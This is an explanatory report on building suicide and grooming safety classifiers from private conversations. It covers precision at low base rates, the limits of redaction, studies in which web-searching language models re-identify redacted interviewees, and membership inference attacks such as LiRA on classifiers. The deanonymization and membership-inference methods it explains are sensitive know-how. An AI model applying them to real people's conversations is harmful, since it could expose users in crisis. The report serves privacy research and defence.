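# Training safety classifiers on sensitive conversations that cannot safely be shared

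## What do these classifiers do, and why are their training examples so hard to get?

A safety classifier is a model that labels whether a message or conversation shows a particular harm. Chat services and online platforms use these classifiers to detect talk of suicide, abuse, grooming (an adult winning a child's trust for sexual ends) and similar harms. Developers train them on examples, and the best examples are real conversations in which the harm occurred. Those conversations are among the most private texts people produce, which makes them especially dangerous to collect, copy or share.

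### From labelled examples to a helpline banner

Anthropic runs a small model over active conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot site, to detect when a user might need support over suicide or self-harm. When the model flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to a helpline, a chat with a trained person or other resources in the user's country. The company ThroughLine supplies the contacts and maintains a network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries.

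Developers generally make such a classifier the same way. They first write down what counts as the harm. People then read conversations and label each one as a positive (it shows the harm) or as harmless. The developers train an existing language model on these examples until it gives high scores to the positives and low scores to the rest. Finally, they set a threshold, and any new conversation that scores above it triggers the action.

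The correct label for a conversation depends on the company's written definition. Anthropic's published protocol includes users who want help for somebody else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. Under this policy, it is correct to flag a novelist working on a suicide scene, and the banner is meant to appear. Another company could exclude such fiction and would then need the opposite label for the same conversation. One firm's labelled data may therefore not suit another firm, even where the law and the users would allow a transfer.

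Showing a banner by mistake does little harm, but other mistaken actions can do much more. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the maker of ChatGPT handles possible violence. Automated systems, including classifiers, flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. The staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. If the system and reviewers detect acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the parent may get an alert. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, knew of no company that referred suicide cases to law enforcement.

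### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and 1,000 of them are positives, so the base rate (the share of conversations that are positives) is 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of the positives (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
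| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true positives: 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. Eleven of every twelve alarms are false, although the classifier errs on only one harmless conversation in a hundred. The harmless conversations outnumber the positives by 999 to 1, so a small slice of them swamps everything else. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

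precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

To raise precision to 50% in this example at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that some content got past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and said that the company was tuning its thresholds. If a lower threshold raised recall in the example from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, the service would gain 50 true alarms and 19,980 false ones. That may well be acceptable if an alarm only displays a banner, but it plainly is not if an alarm leads to a call to the police. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups better, which usually requires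 better training examples.

### How rare the positives are

The base rate of 0.1% is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of concern. As an illustration, the last column below applies the example's recall and false-positive rate to the message shares. It does not measure OpenAI's own system.

| Sign, as estimated by OpenAI | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Precision per message at 90% recall and 1% false positives |
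|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 4.3% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 2.6% |

In the first row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

These numbers are uncertain, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially. The arithmetic above shows why. The example classifier flags 1.09% of all conversations, about eleven times the true share of positives, so treating its raw flags as a count of people in trouble would greatly overstate the number. No newer estimate has replaced OpenAI's. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still relied on the 0.15% figure in August 2026, and calculated that it would mean more than 1.35 million people a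 week if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

More recent disclosures concern what happens after a conversation is flagged. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that the company gave no baseline for its referral count. Without the number of flags or of real threats, we can't calculate precision or recall from that count. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Outside tests are also hard to interpret. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media saw two parental alerts across 450 teen safety prompts. OpenAI disputed the findings. Calculating recall from this test would require knowing how many of the prompts should have triggered an alert.

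### Why examples are scarce

At a million people a week, a company of OpenAI's size has many positive examples, but they are hard to find and hard to use. Most developers have far fewer users, and a university researcher has none. If the same share held on a service with 100,000 weekly users, about 150 of them would show explicit signs in a given week.

Finding positives is laborious at any scale. At a base rate of 0.1%, annotators who pick conversations at random read a thousand for each positive they find. Using an existing classifier to select candidates reduces this to about twelve in the worked example, but the annotators then never see the 100 positives that the classifier missed, which are the ones a new version would learn most from.

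The content of these conversations also makes them hard to get. NPR's report is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. She had not told her parents, her best friend or her therapist how bad things were, but she had told ChatGPT over months. The log, nearly 1,800 pages long, came to light only when the friend looked through her laptop. It would be a very instructive example for a developer, but Rottenberg seems not to have expected anyone to read it. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chat services lack protections equivalent to those of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that users disclose such things without a clear idea of whether the company will keep them or train on them. Anthropic does test its models on real exchanges about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm that users shared through a feedback button, but someone in the middle of a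 crisis may not choose to press it.

Conversations often include or describe people other than the user. Someone who asks Claude how to help a suicidal brother describes the brother, who has not agreed to share that information. A grooming chat has two parties, one of whom is a child. Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* that one user's data can contain personal information about another, so protecting everything a user wrote does not necessarily protect that user.

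Reliable labels are also hard to get. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that clinicians judge suicide risk by weighing many signals together, from explicit statements to oblique remarks about being a burden or feeling cut off from other people. Risk runs along a spectrum from self-harm without any wish to die, through passive and active thoughts of suicide, to planning and an attempt, and a person can move both ways along it within one conversation. A classifier with two labels has to divide that spectrum somewhere. Later events don't settle whether a label was right, either. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The label can only record signs of risk, and clinicians disagree about those. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists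 whether a model's responses in serious mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. Judging a response is different from judging a user's risk, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it gives little reason to trust a single annotator. Asking several clinicians would help, but it would mean showing the conversation to more people.

Finally, the warning signs may be spread across several messages or conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which one conversation contains a subtle hint of harmful intent and a later request looks ordinary unless the reader knows about that hint. To handle these cases, OpenAI had a model write "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, kept for a limited time. To train a classifier on such cases, a developer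 needs the whole history, labelled. Each training example then covers weeks or months of a person's conversations instead of a single sentence, and every added page makes the person easier to recognise.

### What researchers use instead

Much research therefore uses public substitutes. Reddit is a common source because it has forums where people write about suicidal thoughts and mental illness, and the posts are plentiful and public. But people compose these posts for strangers, and no chatbot replies. A classifier trained on them gets no examples of someone asking an ambiguous question to see how a chatbot reacts, or sliding toward a crisis over forty messages. The labels also tend to take little effort to produce, since researchers often infer them from the forum where a post appeared or from the writer's own mention of a diagnosis.

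Crowd-written dialogues at least have two sides. In ESConv, a crowd-sourced collection, one participant describes an emotional problem and another, trained to offer support, responds. But the participants knew they were producing data, and a trained human supporter does not write like a chatbot. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used ESConv and therapy transcripts to stand in for vulnerable users, and took its harmless examples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The paper studied privacy leaks, but if a developer trained a product's classifier on that mixture, the classifier could score well by telling human supporters from chatbots, without learning much about distress.

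Grooming research has the same weakness and a worse one. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that the two original public datasets, PAN12 and ChatCoder2, take their grooming examples from Perverted Justice, a website whose adult volunteers posed as children to catch offenders. A third, PANC, combines ChatCoder2's grooming chats with harmless ones from PAN12. The volunteers often tried to get the offender to be sexually explicit and to arrange a meeting. A real child usually does neither, and linguists have found that the decoy chats lack some features of real grooming, such as overt persuasion and sexual extortion. The harmless examples are also skewed, because they come from chatrooms where strangers meet, some of them for cybersex, rather than from conversations among relatives, friends or partners.

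Public datasets also contain far too many positives, which makes any classifier tested on them look better than it would in practice. One conventionally trained model in the grooming study reached a precision of 88%, with a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Those figures imply that roughly a tenth of the test cases were grooming. If one conversation in a thousand were grooming, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision below 8%. The 88% is correct for the dataset, but it doesn't predict the precision a platform's moderators would see.

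### Three ways to harm the people in the data

None of these substitutes works well enough to remove the need for real conversations. Using real conversations exposes the people in them to three separate dangers, and protecting against one may not protect against the others.

Even without a hack, someone may see the raw text, because annotators and reviewers read the conversations as part of their job. OpenAI limits their access, keeps the work inside secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material, and a worker who felt like someone who "read people's diaries for a living".

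Someone may recognise the person in a conversation even if it doesn't name them. If it mentions a job, an illness and a small town, that may be enough for a colleague or a former partner to identify them. Every copy of the text carries this risk, even when its readers are authorised to see it.

The finished model may also reveal information about its training conversations, even if no outsider ever sees the training data. A classifier can end up more confident about the examples it was trained on than about similar conversations it has never processed. Hughes and colleagues showed that an outsider who already has a conversation can use this difference to test whether the developer trained on it. If the outsider finds that a conversation was a positive example for a suicide classifier, they also learn that the developer had marked its writer as at risk.

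## Can a conversation be made anonymous by removing identifying details?

Removing identifying details makes a conversation safer to handle, but it rarely makes a detailed one anonymous. Software finds most names, phone numbers and addresses written in the usual way. It is much worse at finding the job, family situation or sequence of events that could let somebody recognise the writer. In a conversation about suicide or abuse, a safety classifier often needs to learn from these details.

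### How de-identification works

Software that removes identifying details first has to find them. Most tools use named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks the words that refer to people, places and organisations. They also use pattern rules to find details with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, works this way. A newer approach is to ask a large language model to mark anything in the text that could identify someone.

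The developer can then mask, generalise or replace each detail. "Leeds" becomes PLACE if masked, "a city in northern England" if generalised, and "Bristol" if replaced. Masking is simple, but users don't type placeholders. If a developer masks the positive examples and not the harmless ones, the classifier may learn to treat a placeholder as a sign of danger. Replacement keeps the text natural, provided that the software uses the same substitute throughout a conversation. Otherwise "Tom" could become "Mark" in one message and "Luis" in the next, and one abusive partner would look like two different men.

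Researchers who work with sensitive conversations usually use both software and human readers to remove identifying details. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to users' delusions, passed its transcripts through Presidio and through Faker, a program that generates fake names and numbers. Eight members of the team then read the passages they might use and removed what the software had missed. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) kept the recordings inside a Lebanese helpline. Software there transcribed the calls and removed names, places and organisations, and the analysts received only the redacted text.

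These arrangements reduce the number of people who learn who the callers are, which is worth doing even if the text is never shared outside the organisation. They don't necessarily make the text safe to publish. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) studied more than 1.5 million conversations that Crisis Text Line, a US text-message counselling service, had already redacted, and still judged them too private to share publicly. Under EU law, text that has lost only its direct identifiers generally remains personal data.

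According to *DialogPII* (2026), research on de-identification has also concentrated on medical documents such as discharge summaries, and few multilingual resources exist for dialogue. The patient's details appear in predictable places in a discharge summary, whereas someone in a chat may mention a town in one message, a job twenty messages later and a child's illness the following week.

### The details that identify a person can also show the risk

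Consider an invented message to a chatbot:

> This is Dana Reyes. I'm the only night vet in Eastmere, so I have the keys to the drug cabinet. My husband took the twins to his mother's on Sunday. I keep thinking about Friday, when nobody else is on shift.

A masking tool might return this:

> This is NAME. I'm the only night vet in PLACE, so I have the keys to the drug cabinet. My husband took the twins to his mother's on DATE. I keep thinking about DATE, when nobody else is on shift.

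The direct identifiers are gone, but anyone who knows Dana would still recognise her. The remaining details are indirect identifiers, and nearly all of them are relevant to how much danger she is in.

| Detail | Who might recognise her by it | What it suggests about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Night vet with keys to the drug cabinet | Colleagues and clients | She has access to a means of suicide |
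| Husband left with the twins | Husband, relatives, neighbours | She has just suffered a loss and may be isolated |
| Alone at work on Friday | Anyone who knows the rota | She may have chosen a time when nobody would interrupt |

Masking has already removed useful information, because a reader could tell from "Friday" that the danger was days away but can't tell that from DATE. A more cautious editor could generalise the whole message to "I work in healthcare, someone close to me left recently, and I keep thinking about a time when I'll be alone." Hardly anyone could identify Dana from that. But if the message is still labelled "planning suicide", the classifier has to learn that label from a vague, sad message. It could learn to flag vague sadness, which would add false alarms, or fail to learn to recognise access to a means of suicide, which would lower recall.

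A tool that finds identifiers can also miss sensitive content, such as a question about how much cannabis to take. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 conversations from WildChat, whose creators had already run Presidio over the collection. A commercial detector still found personal identifiers in more than 70% of the queries. Many of these were organisations or characters in stories, so far fewer than 70% exposed a real person, but the researchers found a real passport number. Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive matters that identifier detection doesn't cover, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

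A developer training a safety classifier has to keep the sensitive content of a conversation because the model must learn to recognise it. Removing identifying details therefore leaves the most harmful part of the text in place, and the writer is safe only if nobody connects it to them.

### How often strangers can make the connection

Until recently, identifying the writer of a redacted text took patience and some skill. Language models that can search the web have made it easier, because they can look for public pages that match the details in a transcript and propose a name.

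Much of the evidence comes from 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and used a model to look for it. Li compared the papers with the transcripts by hand and judged six of the matches correct. Some were dissertations, which have a single author, while others narrowed the search to a group of co-authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

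Li identified the scientists in six of 24 interviews, or 25%, but had picked those 24 because they offered the most to search for. Six is only 5% of the 125 scientists. In several of the identified interviews, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out the revealing details bit by bit. A supportive chatbot does much the same when it asks what happened next. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

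In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews. They judged that their system had named nine correctly and two wrongly. In the other 22 cases, it refused or gave no name. They too had to check the answers by hand, because nobody had published the scientists' names.

Lermen and colleagues studied people who had publicly linked their accounts on two sites, so the correct matches were known. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles, hid the links, and searched for the owners among about 89,000 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The system found 45.1% of them at a setting where 99% of its answers were right. An older statistical method found 0.1%. The people in this test had not hidden their identities, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who try to.

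Another of their experiments is more relevant to long chat logs because it shows how trivial facts can together identify a person. The researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match each user across them. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

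Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, built 822 invented interviews around real people so that they could check each attacker's guess against a known identity. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and had linked to public pages about themselves. A model wrote each interview from those public facts, and the researchers removed the names. The five best attacking systems each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Without web search, three freely downloadable models still identified 15 to 28% from what they had learned in training.

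Wen and Li then tested whether masking helped, using 143 interviews in which at least one system had already identified the interviewee. After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one attacker still named the right person in 85.3% of them, and the average attacker's success rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. Because the sample included only interviews that had already been identified, these figures don't measure how often a randomly chosen redacted text would be identified. The researchers had also removed people's names before the first attack, so Presidio found little left to mask and changed only 0.42% of the characters. The experiment does show that ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a period of years, can identify a person without any name.

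Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34.2%. Some attackers noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcript errors and still named the right person. False details also create a problem for a safety classifier, since changing Dana's job could take away her access to the drug cabinet.

Wen and Li's result for real interviews is much lower. Across all 1,250 Anthropic transcripts, they counted 43 matches (3.4%) in which the same person came up in at least three of four runs. They had no answer key, so some of these matches may be wrong, and the attack may have missed other identifiable people. In the tests on invented interviews, attackers sometimes had the right person in their search results but chose another answer, and 81.6% of those answers named a specific, unrelated person. If someone used this attack on leaked crisis conversations, a wrong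 answer could lead people to believe that a stranger is suicidal.

### What carries over to people seeking help

Success at identifying people depended heavily on how much information about their work was online, so neither 48% nor 3.4% is an estimate for crisis conversations. Counting only confident answers, the attackers in *AGENTDOXX* identified 51% of professors on average and 6% of actors. A professor's research is indexed and distinctive, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. Someone who tells a chatbot about debts and a divorce may have no public page that mentions either, so a stranger with a search engine would probably find them harder to identify than a professor.

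If a person described the same crisis on Reddit, an attacker could match that post to the conversation, and the film experiment suggests that a log covering several months would be easier to match. The models an attacker could use are also improving quickly. On the 143 sampled interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%. A developer can't take back a dataset once others have copied it, so the dataset has to withstand future models as well as today's.

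A relative or partner is a more serious threat than a stranger, and doesn't need the web. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *A False Sense of Privacy*. Their attacker already knows three facts about a person, perhaps from knowing them personally, and searches a redacted collection for the record that fits best. After a commercial tool had removed the identifiers from patient descriptions, the attacker could still learn 74% of the information in the original records from the matches.

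The experiment made recognition easier than in real life in two ways, and harder in one. The three facts were reworded from the record itself, and a husband's memory would be less exact. The descriptions came from medical licensing exam questions, which contain more distinctive facts than most chats. But a husband knows far more than three facts. Dana's husband would recognise the twins, the Sunday and the drug cabinet, and would then learn about Friday. Someone who had asked a chatbot how to leave a violent partner could be in physical danger if that partner recognised them.

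None of the published experiments described here used actual partners or relatives, or measured how often they would come across such a dataset. They are unlikely to see the text if only a few vetted staff have access to it, and much more likely to if anyone can download it.

### How much better the newer tools are

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests tools that remove identifying details by measuring whether an attacker can still find the person. Developers used to measure the share of identifiers removed, which can mislead because a birth date narrows the search far more than a gender does. The researchers drew 100 profiles from US census survey data and had a model write each one into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. Most of the texts contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation and date of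 birth. After a tool had cleaned the text, a language model acting as the attacker tried to infer the missing details. The researchers counted the person as re-identified if the attacker recovered the direct identifier, or if the recovered details gave it a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person in the US population.

*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) built a Malaysian version and added OpenAI Privacy Filter, a tool for masking personal information. The table gives the share of people re-identified. "Unusual form" covers slang, odd formatting and partly hidden numbers. In the last column, the text contains no direct identifiers and only hints at indirect ones.

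| Test and tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: no cleaning | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| US: Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| US: Azure, Microsoft's commercial tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| US: GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| US: average of all tools tested | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Malaysian English: no cleaning | 100% | 91% | 35% |
| Malaysian English: Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% |
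| Malaysian English: OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 18% |
| Malaysian English: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same Anthropic prompt | 21% | 24% | 7% |

Both teams chose profiles that were easy to single out, so this is a stress test. The two halves used different attackers, but within each half the tools clearly struggled with unusual forms. That is a bad sign for crisis chats, which people may type quickly, with slang and misspellings. The evidence on implied details is less clear. Presidio barely helped in the US test but nearly removed the risk in the Malaysian one, where the researchers rewrote 61 of the 100 texts by hand to strengthen the clues.

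How well these tools work also depends on the language. In texts written in Bahasa Malaysia, OpenAI Privacy Filter left 63% of people identifiable on average across the standard and unusual forms. Presidio left 40% but badly damaged the text, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 means the original wording is intact. Azure's good results in the US test also came partly from deleting words that identified nobody.

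In a more ambitious method, one model simulates an attacker by guessing personal facts from the text, and another rewrites the passages that revealed them. The two repeat this until the guesses fail. In the US test, this cut re-identification from standard identifiers to 2% when the developer listed every relevant type of detail in advance. When the list covered only five of the fifteen types, 44% of people remained identifiable. A complete list is hard to write for crisis conversations because almost any detail of a person's life can be distinctive.

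*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) introduces AURA, a system that uses a model with web search to list the details in each transcript that could identify that particular person. A rewriting loop then locates the risky phrases. AURA generates several sets of replacements for those phrases alone and picks the set that reveals the least, breaking ties by the amount of information lost. The researchers tested it on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. They also counted how many of 4,758 pieces of information about the interviewees and their views a reader could still recover.

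| Method | People still identified, out of 53 (range over three attackers) | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a model, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One request to a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Earlier rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list for each transcript | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Rewriting with random noise, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
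| Rewriting with random noise, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA beats the earlier rewriting method on both counts and is the most promising of these tools for text that has to leave a company. But it carries no formal guarantee, and it was tested against attackers who search the web, not against someone like a husband who could recognise his own family. The usefulness score comes from interviews about AI at work, and it doesn't measure whether the lost information matters to a suicide classifier. Losing a quarter of the information in a conversation might do no harm, or it might remove the details about means and timing that the classifier needs.

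Using such a tool can expose the conversation. If the developer sends the raw text to an outside company's model for cleaning, that company receives the details the cleaning was meant to remove, and web searches about those details could leak them further. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, therefore ran the rewriting loop on models small enough for an ordinary graphics card. A simple version made far too many edits because the small model kept flagging leaks that weren't there, so the researchers added a step that checks each supposed leak before the text is edited. On 885 Reddit posts disclosing health conditions, this cut the attacker's success from 49% to 11%. A model used as a judge scored the results 6.9 out of 10 for preserving meaning, compared with 5.4 for the simple version.

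In that experiment, the private fact to hide was the health condition. A developer building a classifier for mental health crises would instead have to tell the tool to hide the person's identity but keep the illness visible. Dana's message shows how hard it can be to separate the two.

None of these studies trained a safety classifier on the cleaned text, so the loss of recall is unknown. A developer who lawfully holds the original conversations could measure it by training one copy of a model on the originals and another on the cleaned versions, then comparing their recall at the same false-positive rate. Both copies should be tested on unaltered conversations, because real users will still type names, places and days of the week.

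## What can a stranger learn from the finished classifier?

A stranger who already has a conversation can sometimes work out whether a developer trained a safety classifier on it. Published attacks don't recover whole conversations from a classifier. The danger depends on how much of the model's output a service reveals and is greatest when the developer publishes the model itself.

### Why a score gives something away

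Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the correct label for each example. A general pattern is usually enough to predict the label. When no pattern fits, the model can memorise the example instead, which explains its extra confidence about conversations it was trained on.

The test that exploits this is called membership inference. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A referee trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a text from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker sees the text and its label, queries the model, and guesses whether the text came from the training data.

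In the simplest attack, the attacker takes the probability that the target model gives to the true label and calls the text a member if the logarithm is high enough:

loss score = log *p*(target)

This works badly because some conversations are easy. A blunt statement of suicidal intent gets a confident score whether or not the developer trained on it. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this with a reference model, which is a similar classifier trained on other data. In its simplest form, the attacker subtracts the reference model's value:

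LiRA score = log *p*(target) − log *p*(reference)

The probabilities below are invented. Dana is the night vet from the earlier example.

| Conversation | Target | Reference | Loss score | LiRA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt statement of intent, not in the training data | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dana's message, in the training data | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

The loss score ranks the wrong conversation first. LiRA picks out Dana's because a similar model that wasn't trained on her message classified it with little confidence.

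In the original, more elaborate version of LiRA, Carlini and colleagues trained between 64 and 256 extra models to estimate how confident a model would be about each example with and without training on it. They also showed why an attack's average accuracy can mislead. On one image classifier, the loss attack guessed correctly 60% of the time, but among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. They therefore recommend reporting the share of members an attack catches at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly called members), such as 0.1%.

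### Borderline conversations leak most

Hughes and colleagues applied both scores to safety classifiers they built from three Llama models and one Gemma model, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used five public datasets of harmful prompts, attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, ordinary chats, emotional support dialogues and therapy sessions. For each test, they trained two classifiers on separate halves of the data, then attacked each one using the other as the reference.

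They trained every classifier in two ways, by adjusting all its weights and with LoRA, which uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the share of training examples that LiRA correctly identified at a 5% false-positive rate, as a range over the four models. Random guessing would identify 5%.

| What the classifier reads | Trained with LoRA | All weights trained |
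|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 8.6–17.0% | 32.7–49.1% |
| One conversation with several turns | 10.9–12.7% | 1.0–12.0% |
| Several conversations from one user | 6.7–18.9% | 6.7–15.4% |
| All three kinds | 8.5–14.0% | 20.0–30.2% |

To find the most exposed examples, the researchers then trained a third classifier on separate data and kept the candidates for which it gave the recorded label the lowest probability. The attack worked much better on these borderline cases. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. For classifiers trained with LoRA, the AUC rose by 0.12 to 0.16 on harmless examples and by 0.04 to 0.08 on harmful ones. For borderline distress conversations, it exceeded 0.75.

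This happens because LiRA subtracts the reference model's confidence from the target's. When a conversation is easy, both models are confident and the difference is almost zero. When it is ambiguous, the reference model has no general pattern to rely on, so if the target is confident anyway, it has probably memorised the answer. Leakage was strongest for controversial topics and hate speech, where labels depend on judgement, and usually weaker for financial crime and drug abuse.

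That is bad news for crisis detection, because the people whose disclosures were veiled or ambiguous are likely to be the most exposed.

### What the 19% figure means

Hughes and colleagues report in their abstract that, by targeting borderline cases, an attacker can recover 19% of the conversations showing distress at a 5% false-positive rate, 3.5 times as many as with the best existing methods. But the only matching number in their detailed results is the 18.9% in the table above, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and they list it in the appendix among the experiments without borderline selection. That figure also covers distress and harmless conversations together. So the 19% seems to come from ordinary LiRA applied to the whole pool of candidates.

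The factor of 3.5 fits that reading. Dividing 19% by 3.5 gives 5.4%, which is barely better than guessing, and the loss score also did barely better than guessing on this classifier (AUC 0.51). The factor therefore probably compares LiRA with the loss score. For borderline distress conversations, the paper gives the AUC but no clear figure for the share an attacker would identify at a low false-positive rate.

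As with a classifier's own alarms, the value of a match depends on how common true members are among the candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the same recall and false-positive rate give these results:

| Candidates in the training data | Members caught | Non-members wrongly matched | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 79% |
| 10% | 190 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 30% |
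| 1% | 19 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 3.7% |

The experiments used an even split. Hughes and colleagues at one point describe the 5% as the share of flagged candidates that are false alarms, which would make 95% of matches right in every row. This misstates what a false-positive rate measures, and the bottom row shows how large the difference can be.

A company with hundreds of millions of users probably trains on a minute fraction of their conversations, so the chance that a randomly picked log was used in training is below 1%. The chance is higher if the conversation triggered a helpline banner or the user submitted it through a feedback button. It may be very high at a small counselling service that trains on nearly every crisis chat, but there the attacker can already assume that a chat was used and learns little from the test.

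A further experiment suggests that some people face a much higher risk. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish posts in Reddit's depression forum from posts in four other health forums. Ordinary LiRA reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, and the borderline version reached 0.867. At a 1% false-positive rate, the borderline version identified 31 to 38% of the borderline members. If those rates held, about a quarter of matches would be correct even when only 1% of the candidates were members.

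The result at a 1% false-alarm rate may not hold up, because the test was too small to measure a rate that low. It used only 20 borderline examples per label, which left about 40 non-members for each classifier, and one false alarm among 40 is already 2.5%. The test does support the narrower claim that borderline examples leak more than typical ones.

All the training sets were small too, with 800 examples for the distress classifiers and 2,000 for most of the others. A production classifier trained on far more data might memorise less of each example. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't attack any commercial system.

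### Who could run the test

The attacker needs the text of the conversation, its label, the classifier's probabilities and a reasonable reference model. The label is the easiest to get, since there are only two and the attacker can try both. Hughes and colleagues suggest using a published safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, as the reference. But in their own experiments, the reference had the same design as the target and was trained on the same kind of data, which an outsider would find hard to match.

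A partner who has gone through someone's phone, a hacker with leaked chat logs, or the other person in a grooming chat could have the text of a conversation. They would already know what it says, but they would gain evidence that a company had kept it, trained on it and labelled its writer as at risk. That evidence might matter in a custody dispute or to an employer. Users could also run the test on their own conversations to check whether a company had used them without permission, although one match would be weak proof.

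The probabilities are harder to get. A company that sells its classifier as a moderation tool may return scores to customers, but a chatbot user sees only whether a banner appears or the chatbot refuses to answer, and so can't run the attack as Hughes and colleagues did.

Withholding scores doesn't rule out membership inference altogether. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues recovered much of the missing information by repeatedly making small changes to an input until its label changed. A model's answers tend to be more stable around examples it trained on, so an input that must be altered more is more likely to have been in the training data. On images, the attack matched the best score-based attack with about 2,500 queries per example. On tables of personal data such as hospital records, it came within four percentage points with 10,000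 queries. *Sampling Attacks* (2020) also infers membership by repeatedly querying a classifier that returns no scores.

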